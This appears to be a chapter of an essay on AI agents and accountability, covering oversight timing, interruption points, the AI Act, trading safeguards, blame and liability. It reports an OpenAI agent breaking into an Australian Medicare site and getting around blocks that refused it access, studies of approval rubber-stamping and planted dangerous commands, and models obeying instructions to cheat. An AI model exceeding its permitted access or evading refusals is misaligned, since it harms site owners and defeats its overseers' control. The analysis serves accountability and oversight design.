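The letter promises that the retailer's agent will in future give suppliers five working days to reply before it cancels a contract. In the run that went wrong, the agent took 140 actions in 12 minutes, or about one every five seconds. Someone at the retailer could hardly have read one log entry before the next appeared, and the supplier did not know that the agent was running.

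### Three intervals

Time matters to accountability at three stages. While the agent is working, the interval between its actions determines whether anyone can step in. After harm occurs, the affected party is losing something without knowing it until the harm is discovered, which took two days in the supplier's case. After discovery, the affected party still has to wait for someone to explain what happened and put it right.

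Agents shorten the interval between actions, which is the problem behind Coeckelbergh's remark that the question "Why?" can come too late. They don't automatically shorten the other two intervals, and they may lengthen the time before anyone discovers what was done. An employee who cancels a contract knows she has done it and may well call the supplier. When software cancels one contract among thousands, perhaps nobody at the firm knows until the supplier complains.

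Long waits for an answer are an old problem, and they undermine some purposes of accountability more than others. A court can award compensation years later, and engineers can learn from an old error if they still have the records. But a supplier that loses £2,000 of orders a week may go out of business before it receives any compensation.

### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 US time (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the safeguards typical of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into the site after failing to get unpublished data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages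 that the government tabled in parliament in November.

| Australian date | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare site | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
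| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency takes the site offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

OpenAI knew about the break-in for at least 29 days before Services Australia did. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had since learned to tell people even when it had only partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without the company's email.

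That admission is more troubling than the 29 days, because the break-in could have stayed undiscovered indefinitely. Discovery depended on OpenAI searching its own records, and others would learn of it only if OpenAI then decided to tell someone. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the break-in only when it reviewed its training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face, and perhaps nobody would have looked without that more conspicuous attack.

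A legal deadline could have removed part of the delay. In most cases, the GDPR requires an organisation to notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach. A similar rule for break-ins by agents, counted from 12 August, would have required notice to Australia by 15 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, and a deadline that starts with awareness gives a firm some reason not to look for break-ins. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

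The Australian side lost time too. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 in the morning, at an address for security tip-offs from the public, and staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office heard eight days after that. Services Australia was a forum for OpenAI's account, but it also had to account to its minister and the public. Its security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. Someone in the minister's office suggested contacting the AI Safety Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". This is a small example of Bovens's observation that officials who expect questions adjust their plans in advance.

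The harm seems to have been slight. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The hearing still produced an apology, a promise to notify affected parties immediately in future, and a commitment to review tests going back to November 2025. These measures were nearly as useful in October as they would have been earlier. But if the agent had taken patients' records, those patients would have had no chance to protect themselves for 83 days.

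### What disappears while people wait

An account can also become harder to give as time passes. Nguyen and colleagues include time-related conditions in their list of what makes AI systems unaccountable, and several could arise in the supplier's case. The head of purchasing who approved the policy of not checking small contracts may leave, and her successor can apologise for the policy but can't say why she adopted it. The developer may withdraw the model that made the decision, so that nobody can rerun it with the corrected record. The data firm may close or switch to another matching tool.

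Firms often delete records on a schedule. Suppose the retailer takes three months to reject the supplier's complaint, and the supplier then spends four months finding a lawyer and working out that the data firm was involved. A firm that kept its logs for six months, the minimum that the AI Act sets for high-risk systems, would have deleted record 31 by then.

OpenAI could investigate the Medicare break-in two months later because it still had the records, but searching old records is expensive. According to Information Age, the company said in the week before the hearing that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with help from its own models. Preserving the right material when a complaint arrives is much cheaper. The supplier would do this by asking both firms in its first letter to keep the logs, the system prompt and the model versions, and by asking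 the retailer for a written statement from whoever approved the policy.

### How long agents work without help

The chance to step in also depends on how long agents work unaided, and the best-known measurements of this are easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours has an even chance of completing a job that would take a human expert 12 hours, though the agent itself might finish in 20 minutes.

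METR estimated a time horizon of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. Horizons are much shorter when the agent has to be more reliable. At 80 per cent success, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, is about four hours.

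METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, METR staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

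Agents do less well in everyday work than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that the figures in March were 23 and 13 per cent. In the company's earlier data, which ran to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

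In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from such company data that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. All of these numbers come from AI companies measuring their own researchers' work, so they may not apply to purchasing.

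Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds. For the longest one in a thousand runs, the time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. A more capable model may finish sooner, so a short run does not always mean a small task. These figures may also be out of date, since by August Anthropic was promoting newer models as suitable for runs lasting hours.

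A run of 12 minutes is therefore long for that data but not extraordinary. The supplier's case also shows why a retailer can't use either kind of measurement to judge how dangerous its agent is. The purchasing agent did its damage in one action, and a more reliable agent with the same permissions and false record would have done it too.

### Checking 140 actions

Suppose the retailer makes a person approve every action. At a minute per action, the checks take 140 minutes, nearly 12 times as long as the run, and a reviewer who works seven hours gets through three runs a day. If the agent stops only before irreversible actions, and a run contains five of these, the checks take five minutes and one reviewer can handle 84 runs a day.

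Five may be too many. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers were irreversible, which would be about one in 140. But the estimate came from a model that assessed each action separately, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. A purchasing agent, which places orders and ends contracts, probably takes more actions that are hard to undo.

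The cancellation at action 118 is one of the five, so the agent stops. The manager's screen shows a supplier with nine late deliveries and a proposal to cancel its contract. She has a minute to decide and approves because the proposal looks sensible. She could catch the error, which happened 87 actions earlier, if the screen also showed record 31, which lists the late deliveries under account 4471. If the data firm keeps that record private, an hour would not help her much more than a minute.

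In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss say that meaningful oversight requires the responsible person to have the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm. The manager in this case has the time and authority but lacks the information. Artzt and deVadoss also warn that agents further down a chain may treat an earlier error as fact and turn it into an irreversible action.

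The manager may not have this much time for long. If the retailer's business grows a hundredfold, from 84 runs a day to 8,400, it will need 100 reviewers, and it will be tempted to shorten each review instead of hiring them. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a reported case at Cigna, an American health insurer, where company doctors denied claims in batches and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the manager could approve all 140 actions in under three minutes, and the retailer could still truthfully say that a person had reviewed every one.

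The essay uses "accountability lag" for the growing gap between how fast AI lets an organisation act and how fast the organisation can govern those actions. An extra action costs almost nothing, but someone may have to examine each disputed action individually. The essay therefore suggests asking who would review the additional decisions, investigate failures and answer to the people affected if an organisation used its AI system a hundred times as much. It uses "accountability elasticity" for how much the organisation's capacity to do this work grows with the system.

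Spending at OpenAI suggests how quickly agents' work can grow. In mid-August, OpenAI (2026) put the median researcher's daily use of coding agents at a little over $600. By October its estimate was $2,400, though researchers' working days had not become longer. AI can also increase the capacity to investigate. OpenAI could not have searched 50 petabytes of records with people alone. The capacity to answer is harder to expand, because someone with authority still has to read the supplier's complaint and decide what to do.

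### Where to put the stops

An interruption point is a point in an action chain where the agent must stop until a rule has been applied or a person or the affected party has had a chance to respond. One design makes the agent stop before irreversible acts, but somebody must decide in advance which acts those are, which is not always obvious. The retailer's engineers might class cancelling a contract as reversible because the retailer can reinstate it with a phone call, but the supplier would disagree if it had already laid off a driver because of the cancellation.

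A spending or scope limit is easier to enforce, because software only has to compare two numbers. The retailer could let its agent cancel up to three contracts per run, or any contract worth less than £10,000 a year, and make it stop above that. This would prevent a database error from cutting off half of the retailer's suppliers in an afternoon. It would not help a small supplier whose contract is likely to fall below any limit a large retailer would choose, even if that contract provides most of the supplier's income.

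The retailer could also make its agent stop when work passes to or from another agent. In the supplier's case, this stop would come closest to the error, since the sub-agent returned the false record at action 31. A simple rule could check the result in a fraction of a second, without a person present. The data firm would have to send the account number on its original delivery records, and any result where that number differed from the one requested would be rejected. But the check would catch only the kind of error somebody had anticipated, and the data firm would have to agree to send the number.

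A deployer could also make its agent stop and ask whenever another organisation's system refuses it access, since a refusal is fairly good evidence that the next step involves somebody else's property. In the Medicare case, Australia's prime minister said that the site had blocks "telling the AI agent, 'no'", and that the agent found a way around them.

One workflow may need several of these stops. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* gives the example of an invoice-handling agent that could settle small discrepancies alone and refer unusual ones, along with the supporting records, to a person. A process outside the agent's control would verify any request to change a supplier's bank details.

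### Do reviewers object?

A stop for human review is useful only if the reviewer sometimes says no. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. Daria Hvizdalova, who leads AI adoption at the software company Make, told ITPro that a 99 per cent approval rate probably means the review is a rubber stamp.

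Reviewers who approve 97 per cent of requests may still be paying attention, because a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 per cent of the requests were harmless. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to plant a request that they should refuse.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and its performance did not decline over the session.

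Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product, replacing most approval requests with the automated check. The testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose, and developers may take more care with their own code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in his post on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people tire of approving requests and that the automated check is better than asking them constantly. But he points out that the check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent evidence for the company's related claims about resisting malicious instructions.

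If the testers' rates applied at the retailer, a manager who approved every action would have about a 5 per cent chance of refusing a plainly dangerous one at action 118. If she saw only five requests, her chance would be about 17 per cent. That improvement disappears if she reviews 84 runs a day, because she would then see 420 requests. The cancellation also didn't look dangerous, so her actual chances would probably be lower.

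Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them before it starts work. Some of those rejections must reflect taste more than caution, but people apparently give a plan more attention than a single command. The retailer's manager might have objected to a plan that read "cancel small suppliers with poor delivery records, without contacting them", even though she would have approved each cancellation on its own.

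Experienced users also supervise differently. In Anthropic's February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic thinks users stop approving each step and instead watch and step in when needed. That is plausible for programmers, who can see the code change, but less reassuring for the supplier, because the retailer's manager may never see anything go wrong.

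The agent can also stop itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. Even an agent good at recognising its own doubts would probably not have stopped at action 118, because it had a record of nine late deliveries and no reason to doubt that record.

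### Giving the affected party time

The supplier had reason to doubt the record because it knew it had delivered on time. If the retailer had written, "We intend to cancel your contract because of nine late deliveries; please reply within five working days", the supplier could have answered with its delivery notes. It would not have needed to see record 31 or know that a sub-agent existed.

Requiring an agent to stop before irreversible acts, at spending limits and at handoffs between agents gives the overseer time to check whether an action fits the record. But the overseer works for the retailer and mostly sees what the agent saw. The supplier, as the affected party, can often tell whether the record itself is accurate, and has a much stronger motive to check. Notifying the supplier therefore brings in information that internal review would not have supplied, and gives the supplier a chance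 to object before it has lost anything.

Lawmakers in other fields have required advance notice of some decisions, so that the people affected can object. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an American employer that plans to reject a job applicant because of a background report must first give the applicant a copy of the report. The applicant can then point out, for example, that a criminal record in it belongs to someone with a similar name. The statute does not fix a waiting period, though many employers allow five business days. The 2019 EU regulation on online marketplaces generally required a marketplace to give a seller at least 30 days' notice, with reasons, before completely ending its service to that seller.

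The delay often does little harm. The retailer wanted fewer late deliveries over the coming months, so it would lose little by cancelling a contract a week later, and the agent can carry on with other work in the meantime. Delay does much more harm when a bank suspects fraud, because a warning would let the fraudster move the money. In such cases the agent could take a temporary step, such as freezing a payment, and give notice before making it permanent.

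Notice also has limits that a longer deadline doesn't remove. Services Australia, a large agency with a round-the-clock security team, took almost 36 hours to notice an email about a break-in. A small supplier might miss a message entirely, so the retailer shouldn't treat silence as agreement. If the retailer sends 10,000 notices a week, it will need people to read the replies, because a supplier who is answered only by another agent is no better off than before. Notice can't help when an agent does something nobody planned, so OpenAI could not have warned Services Australia of a break-in it had not intended.

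### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, detect when it malfunctions, and remain aware that people tend to trust such systems too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, will not apply before 2 December 2027.

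The two articles directly address the information and authority in Artzt and deVadoss's definition, but address time only indirectly. A stop button helps someone who is watching at the right moment, and Article 14 doesn't generally require the system to wait for anyone. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, where two people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities. Article 14 also requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks and level of autonomy. A regulator could reasonably conclude from this that an agent that acts every five seconds needs built-in pauses, but the text doesn't settle the question.

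Article 14 does not give the affected party time to object. Under Article 26, a deployer that uses a listed high-risk system to make decisions about people must tell them so, but it need not warn them before a particular decision. Article 73 generally gives the provider up to 15 days after learning of a serious incident to tell the authorities, but does not require the provider to tell the person harmed.

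### What trading firms already do

Financial markets faced this problem earlier. Trading programs can send an order in a fraction of a second, so it is impractical for a person to approve each one. Under a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, brokers must run automatic checks before an order reaches the market and block any that exceeds a preset credit or capital limit or appears to be a mistake. EU rules that took effect in 2018 require similar pre-trade limits on order price and size. They also require firms to have a kill function, which cancels all of their unexecuted orders at once.

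The EU also requires high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time, so that investigators can put events at different firms in the right order. The supplier's case needs a clock standard too, though a less precise one. If the data firm's clock were a minute out, its records would be displaced by about 12 of the purchasing agent's actions.

Knight Capital's trading failure on 1 August 2012 shows why the limits have to be automatic. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and an old function on that server began sending orders by mistake. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and it lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed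 these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading had started, staff could not find what to stop during those 45 minutes. They tried removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse.

The retailer could copy several of these measures by capping the number of cancellations per hour, keeping a switch that suspends the agent, and requiring its data suppliers to synchronise their clocks. But these measures would give the supplier less protection than they give in share trading. Software can recognise an order to buy shares that is a thousand times too large because orders consist of a few standard fields, but a cancellation based on a false record looks the same as one based on a true record. Share orders also have to pass through a broker or an exchange that can reject them, whereas an agent may act through email, a contract system and a dozen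 websites, with no single point where all its actions can be blocked. And a kill function cancels only unfilled orders, so it would not have restored the supplier's contract.

Pre-trade limits and kill functions also leave the decision with the firm and its broker, but one market safeguard gives everyone else time. When the price of an American share stays at the edge of a set band for 15 seconds, the exchanges pause trading in it for five minutes, and anyone who holds the share can work out whether the price makes sense. Five minutes can be enough because the people affected are already watching the market. The supplier isn't watching, so a pause helps it only if the retailer tells it what is about to happen.

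## Whether those who decide have something to lose

A retailer that warns suppliers before cancelling their contracts has to pay someone to read the replies. If a wrongful cancellation hurts only the supplier, the retailer has little reason to spend the money. Mutual exposure, which means that the answerable party also has something to lose, is supposed to give the retailer a reason.

A firm may have to pay damages or a fine, which is financial exposure. The people in it may also feel ashamed when they face someone they harmed, or lose their colleagues' respect, which is moral exposure. Philosophers have been more interested in moral exposure, while most liability law deals with financial exposure.

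### Why blame has to hurt

Vallor and Vierkant reject the usual explanation of the responsibility gap, which is that nobody knew what an autonomous system would do or could control it. They argue that people often lack the same knowledge of and control over their own actions. They cite studies of subliminal priming, including one in which glimpses of a national flag led people to vote for more central parties. They concede that researchers dispute how well such findings replicate, but their argument depends only on the weaker claim that people often can't say what made them act. Someone who hits a friend without thinking still owes the friend an answer, even if he has no reason to offer.

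If responsibility doesn't depend on full knowledge and control, holding people responsible needs another justification. Vallor and Vierkant adopt one from the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who argue that blame is justified because it makes people better at acting responsibly. On this view, responsibility is a skill that needs constant practice rather than a fixed trait, and people maintain it by noticing how others react to them. For example, a driver who could not have avoided an accident may still drive more carefully after meeting the victim.

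People learn from blame only if it can hurt them. The victim's resentment and the wrongdoer's shame give the wrongdoer a motive to change. Vallor and Vierkant call the vulnerability mutual because the wrongdoer could harm the victim and the victim can now hurt the wrongdoer. They conclude that the victim owes the wrongdoer a fair hearing. Software feels no shame, and although the people who build and run it could, their organisations usually divide the work among so many of them that nobody has to face the person harmed.

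Vallor and Vierkant compare two wrong diagnoses, each of which leaves a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a clinician makes the diagnosis in person and can't explain afterwards why she got it wrong. The patient still knows who must answer for it, and the clinician has her reputation, income and confidence at stake. In the second, the patient uploads test results to an automated system, and a medical professional only occasionally checks samples of its output. That professional works in a team with engineers and data scientists who have never met the patient, and it is unclear why any one of them should answer for the mistake.

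They then suppose that the medical professional had also invented, built and deployed the system alone. She may not know why it made the mistake, but she must clearly answer for it. The accountability gap therefore comes from how people organise the work, and a firm can partly close it by organising the work differently. In the sample letter, the head of purchasing admitted that the policy was her mistake and gave the supplier her phone number, which made her a target for its anger.

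Exposing people to blame doesn't help if they have no power to fix the problem. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent who can't rebook a stranded passenger's flight, so the passenger's anger hurts the desk agent and improves nothing. The head of purchasing, by contrast, can change the policy that caused the harm.

Vallor and Vierkant offer less support for the claim that being hurt makes people behave better. They suggest that a patient's sense of betrayal might lead the clinician to check more of her guesses with a colleague. That is plausible, but a clinician who fears blame might also hide her next mistake. American aviation tries to reduce this risk. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a scheme run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, provided there was no accident or crime. The regulator gives up some of its power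 to punish in order to learn about errors that pilots might otherwise conceal.

Vallor and Vierkant also value moral address, in which people confront each other over a wrong, for the trust and self-understanding it creates. The aviation example suggests that moral exposure matters more for recognising a wrong than for learning from it, but it isn't evidence against those benefits.

### What a fine leaves out

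A fine counts as a consequence under Bovens's definition even if nobody at the company feels ashamed. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle a case brought by American states over alleged harm to children on its social media platforms, according to *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It also agreed to limit teenagers' use of its platforms and accept an independent auditor, but denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

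The case did not involve agents, but the retailer could settle with the supplier in the same way. It could restore the contract, pay for the lost orders and introduce a check on delivery records, while insisting that it had done nothing wrong. This would give the supplier redress and protect other suppliers, but it would not give the supplier moral recognition. A court can't order moral recognition because such recognition has to be sincere.

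Fines also do little to limit the power of a retailer that can easily afford them. An order to stop using the agent for cancellations would restrict that power more directly, whether or not the retailer's managers felt remorse.

Deterrence depends on who inside the firm bears the loss. A purchasing manager whose bonus depends on reducing late deliveries may never hear about damages that come out of the legal department's budget. British financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem since 2016 by making banks assign their main areas of business to named senior managers. They can fine or ban a manager if the bank breaks the rules in the manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

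Moral exposure without legal consequences has the opposite weakness. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House, which called it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that the companies could choose to stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

### Whom people blame when a machine acts

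People want someone to blame for a serious harm, but the philosopher John Danaher has argued that when an autonomous system causes the harm, there may be no one who deserves the blame. He calls this a retribution gap. He worries that people will then blame someone who doesn't deserve it, that companies will shift blame to their machines, or that people will lose trust in the law.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested part of this idea in the US, Japan and Germany. They recruited 398 people online and analysed 307 responses, after excluding people who failed an attention test, answered too fast or weren't native speakers. Each participant read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot was an experienced human in one version and an AI system able to make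 its own decisions in the other. Participants then rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, by 0.62 standard deviations in the US, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The AI pilot's average rating was still above the middle of the scale in the US and Germany, and close to the middle in Japan. Participants blamed the general more when he had sent the AI system, by 0.58 standard deviations in the US, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany. Even then, they blamed him less than they blamed the human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. The average responsibility of the pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the AI and human versions.

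These results suggest that people are almost as inclined to blame when a machine is used, but they direct some of the blame at the machine, which can't feel it. That would suit a retailer that tells the supplier, "Our AI made a mistake." The extra blame for the general is more encouraging, because it suggests that people would still blame the retailer to some extent. Kneer and Christen also mention a 2022 study by Feier and colleagues in which superiors received less punishment when they delegated to machines than when they delegated to people.

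The survey asked about responsibility, not punishment, so the desire for retribution is an inference. It also described a war crime, and people may react differently to a lost supply contract.

### Delegation and dishonesty

Moral exposure might also affect how people behave before anyone blames them. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In the main task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying.

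When people reported the numbers themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others had a machine report for them. Of these, about 75 per cent were honest when they had to write explicit rules for what it should report for each roll, about half when they chose the data it would learn from, and only 12 to 16 per cent when they set a goal somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

The participants faced no penalty for lying in any of these groups, so fear of losing money can't explain the differences. More likely, people dislike seeing themselves as liars, and a vague goal lets them profit from a lie without having to spell it out. This supports the idea that moral exposure restrains people, though here they answered to their own consciences and not to a victim. The sums were small and nobody in particular was harmed, so the effect may be weaker when a lie would ruin someone's business.

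"Reduce late deliveries" is also a vague goal. The manager in the supplier's case was not trying to cheat anyone, but a manager who wanted to get rid of small suppliers without hearing their side could give the same instruction.

The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for other people or language models to carry out. The models usually obeyed instructions to cheat fully, while fewer than half of the human agents did, even though they would have earned more by obeying. Adding explicit prohibitions made the models obey less often but usually did not stop them entirely. An employee who feels ashamed of an instruction may refuse it, and a firm loses that safeguard when it replaces the employee with software. However, the experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often.

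### When checking pays

Financial exposure can make up for some of this if the expected cost of causing harm is high enough. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly cancels one contract a year, which costs the supplier £40,000. A human review that would prevent the error costs the retailer £6,000. The review is worthwhile overall because it costs much less than the loss it prevents. But the retailer considers only its own costs, which depend on how likely the supplier is to recover its loss.

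| Chance that the supplier recovers its loss | Retailer's expected payment without a review | Cheaper choice for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | £4,000 | Skip the review |
| 0.15 | £6,000 | No difference |
| 0.5 | £20,000 | Review |

The break-even chance is the cost of the review divided by the supplier's loss, or £6,000 / £40,000 = 0.15. If the chance is only 0.1, the retailer saves £2,000 by skipping the review and leaves the supplier with an expected loss of £36,000.

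Logs and disclosure matter because the supplier must get through several stages to recover anything. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of realising that the cancellation was a mistake and complaining. It then has a 25 per cent chance of obtaining the records that show what the agent relied on, and without them its claim fails. With the records, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the retailer skips the review. If a court could order disclosure, and this raised the chance of obtaining the records to 75 per cent, the overall chance would be 0.3. The retailer would then expect to pay £12,000, and the review would be cheaper.

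A retailer would therefore prefer not to keep a log if it had the choice, because the log makes it easier for the supplier to win. The law can remove this incentive by treating missing records as evidence against the party that should have kept them. If the supplier could proceed with its claim whenever the retailer failed to produce the records, its overall chance of winning would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and deleting the log would raise the retailer's expected payment to £16,000.

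American lawmakers have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal standards agency would publish standards for deploying agents securely, including how to generate tamper-proof logs, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Such logs would make the supplier's evidence more convincing, but the supplier would still need a way to obtain them.

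Even a good claim may not be worth bringing. If the supplier had to spend £25,000 in legal costs that it could not recover, a 50 per cent chance of winning £40,000 would not justify a lawsuit. A retailer that knew this would expect to pay nothing. Courts could compensate for a low chance of recovery by awarding more than the loss, but they seldom do this in contract cases. If the chance were 10 per cent, any award above £60,000 would make the review cheaper than the expected award.

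Checking may also cost far more than £6,000. According to Krishnan, METR president Chris Painter told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that agents often do too much, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail. If an adequate review cost £45,000, the retailer would not pay for one to avoid paying £40,000. A court that asked only whether the retailer had taken reasonable care might then find it not liable. Under strict liability the retailer would have to pay anyway, which could persuade it to stop letting the agent cancel contracts.

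### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive improves the claimant's chances in several of these ways. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so manufacturers must pay for certain harms caused by defective software even if they were not careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it might not cover a project like OpenClaw.

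A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court can limit the disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. It can't use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person.

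None of this helps the supplier, because only natural persons can claim compensation and the directive does not cover a cancelled contract. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data, with exclusions for property and data used for professional purposes. A family whose household agent deleted its photographs would therefore get more help from the directive than a supplier whose business had failed. Claims are also mainly against the manufacturer, so the retailer that used the agent would usually not be the defendant.

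In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law that would have made it easier for people and companies harmed by AI systems to prove that someone was at fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### The Hawley and Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, the American senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make companies and users liable when their agents hack. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. But Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that that law generally applies only to intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

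According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend liability to an operator that knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. A developer would also be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could go to court to stop offences.

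Hawley predicted that companies facing liability would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The deterrence calculation supports his prediction if victims or prosecutors have a reasonable chance of proving their case. After the attack on Hugging Face, a leading developer could hardly argue that it had no reason to know that agents can hack. It could more easily dispute whether its safeguards were reasonable, and outsiders know little about them.

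Murphy says the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". A company can pass the cost of a fine to its shareholders, but executives must serve their own prison sentences. Such personal liability would put the people who make the decisions at risk, as Vallor and Vierkant want, though an executive who fears prison may still feel no shame towards the victim.

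The bill is not law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators have introduced it, and on 9 November Dickinson Wright described what would happen "if it passes". If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and the sponsors will have to start again. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Democrats will have a 56 to 44 majority in the next Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but most bills need 60 votes.

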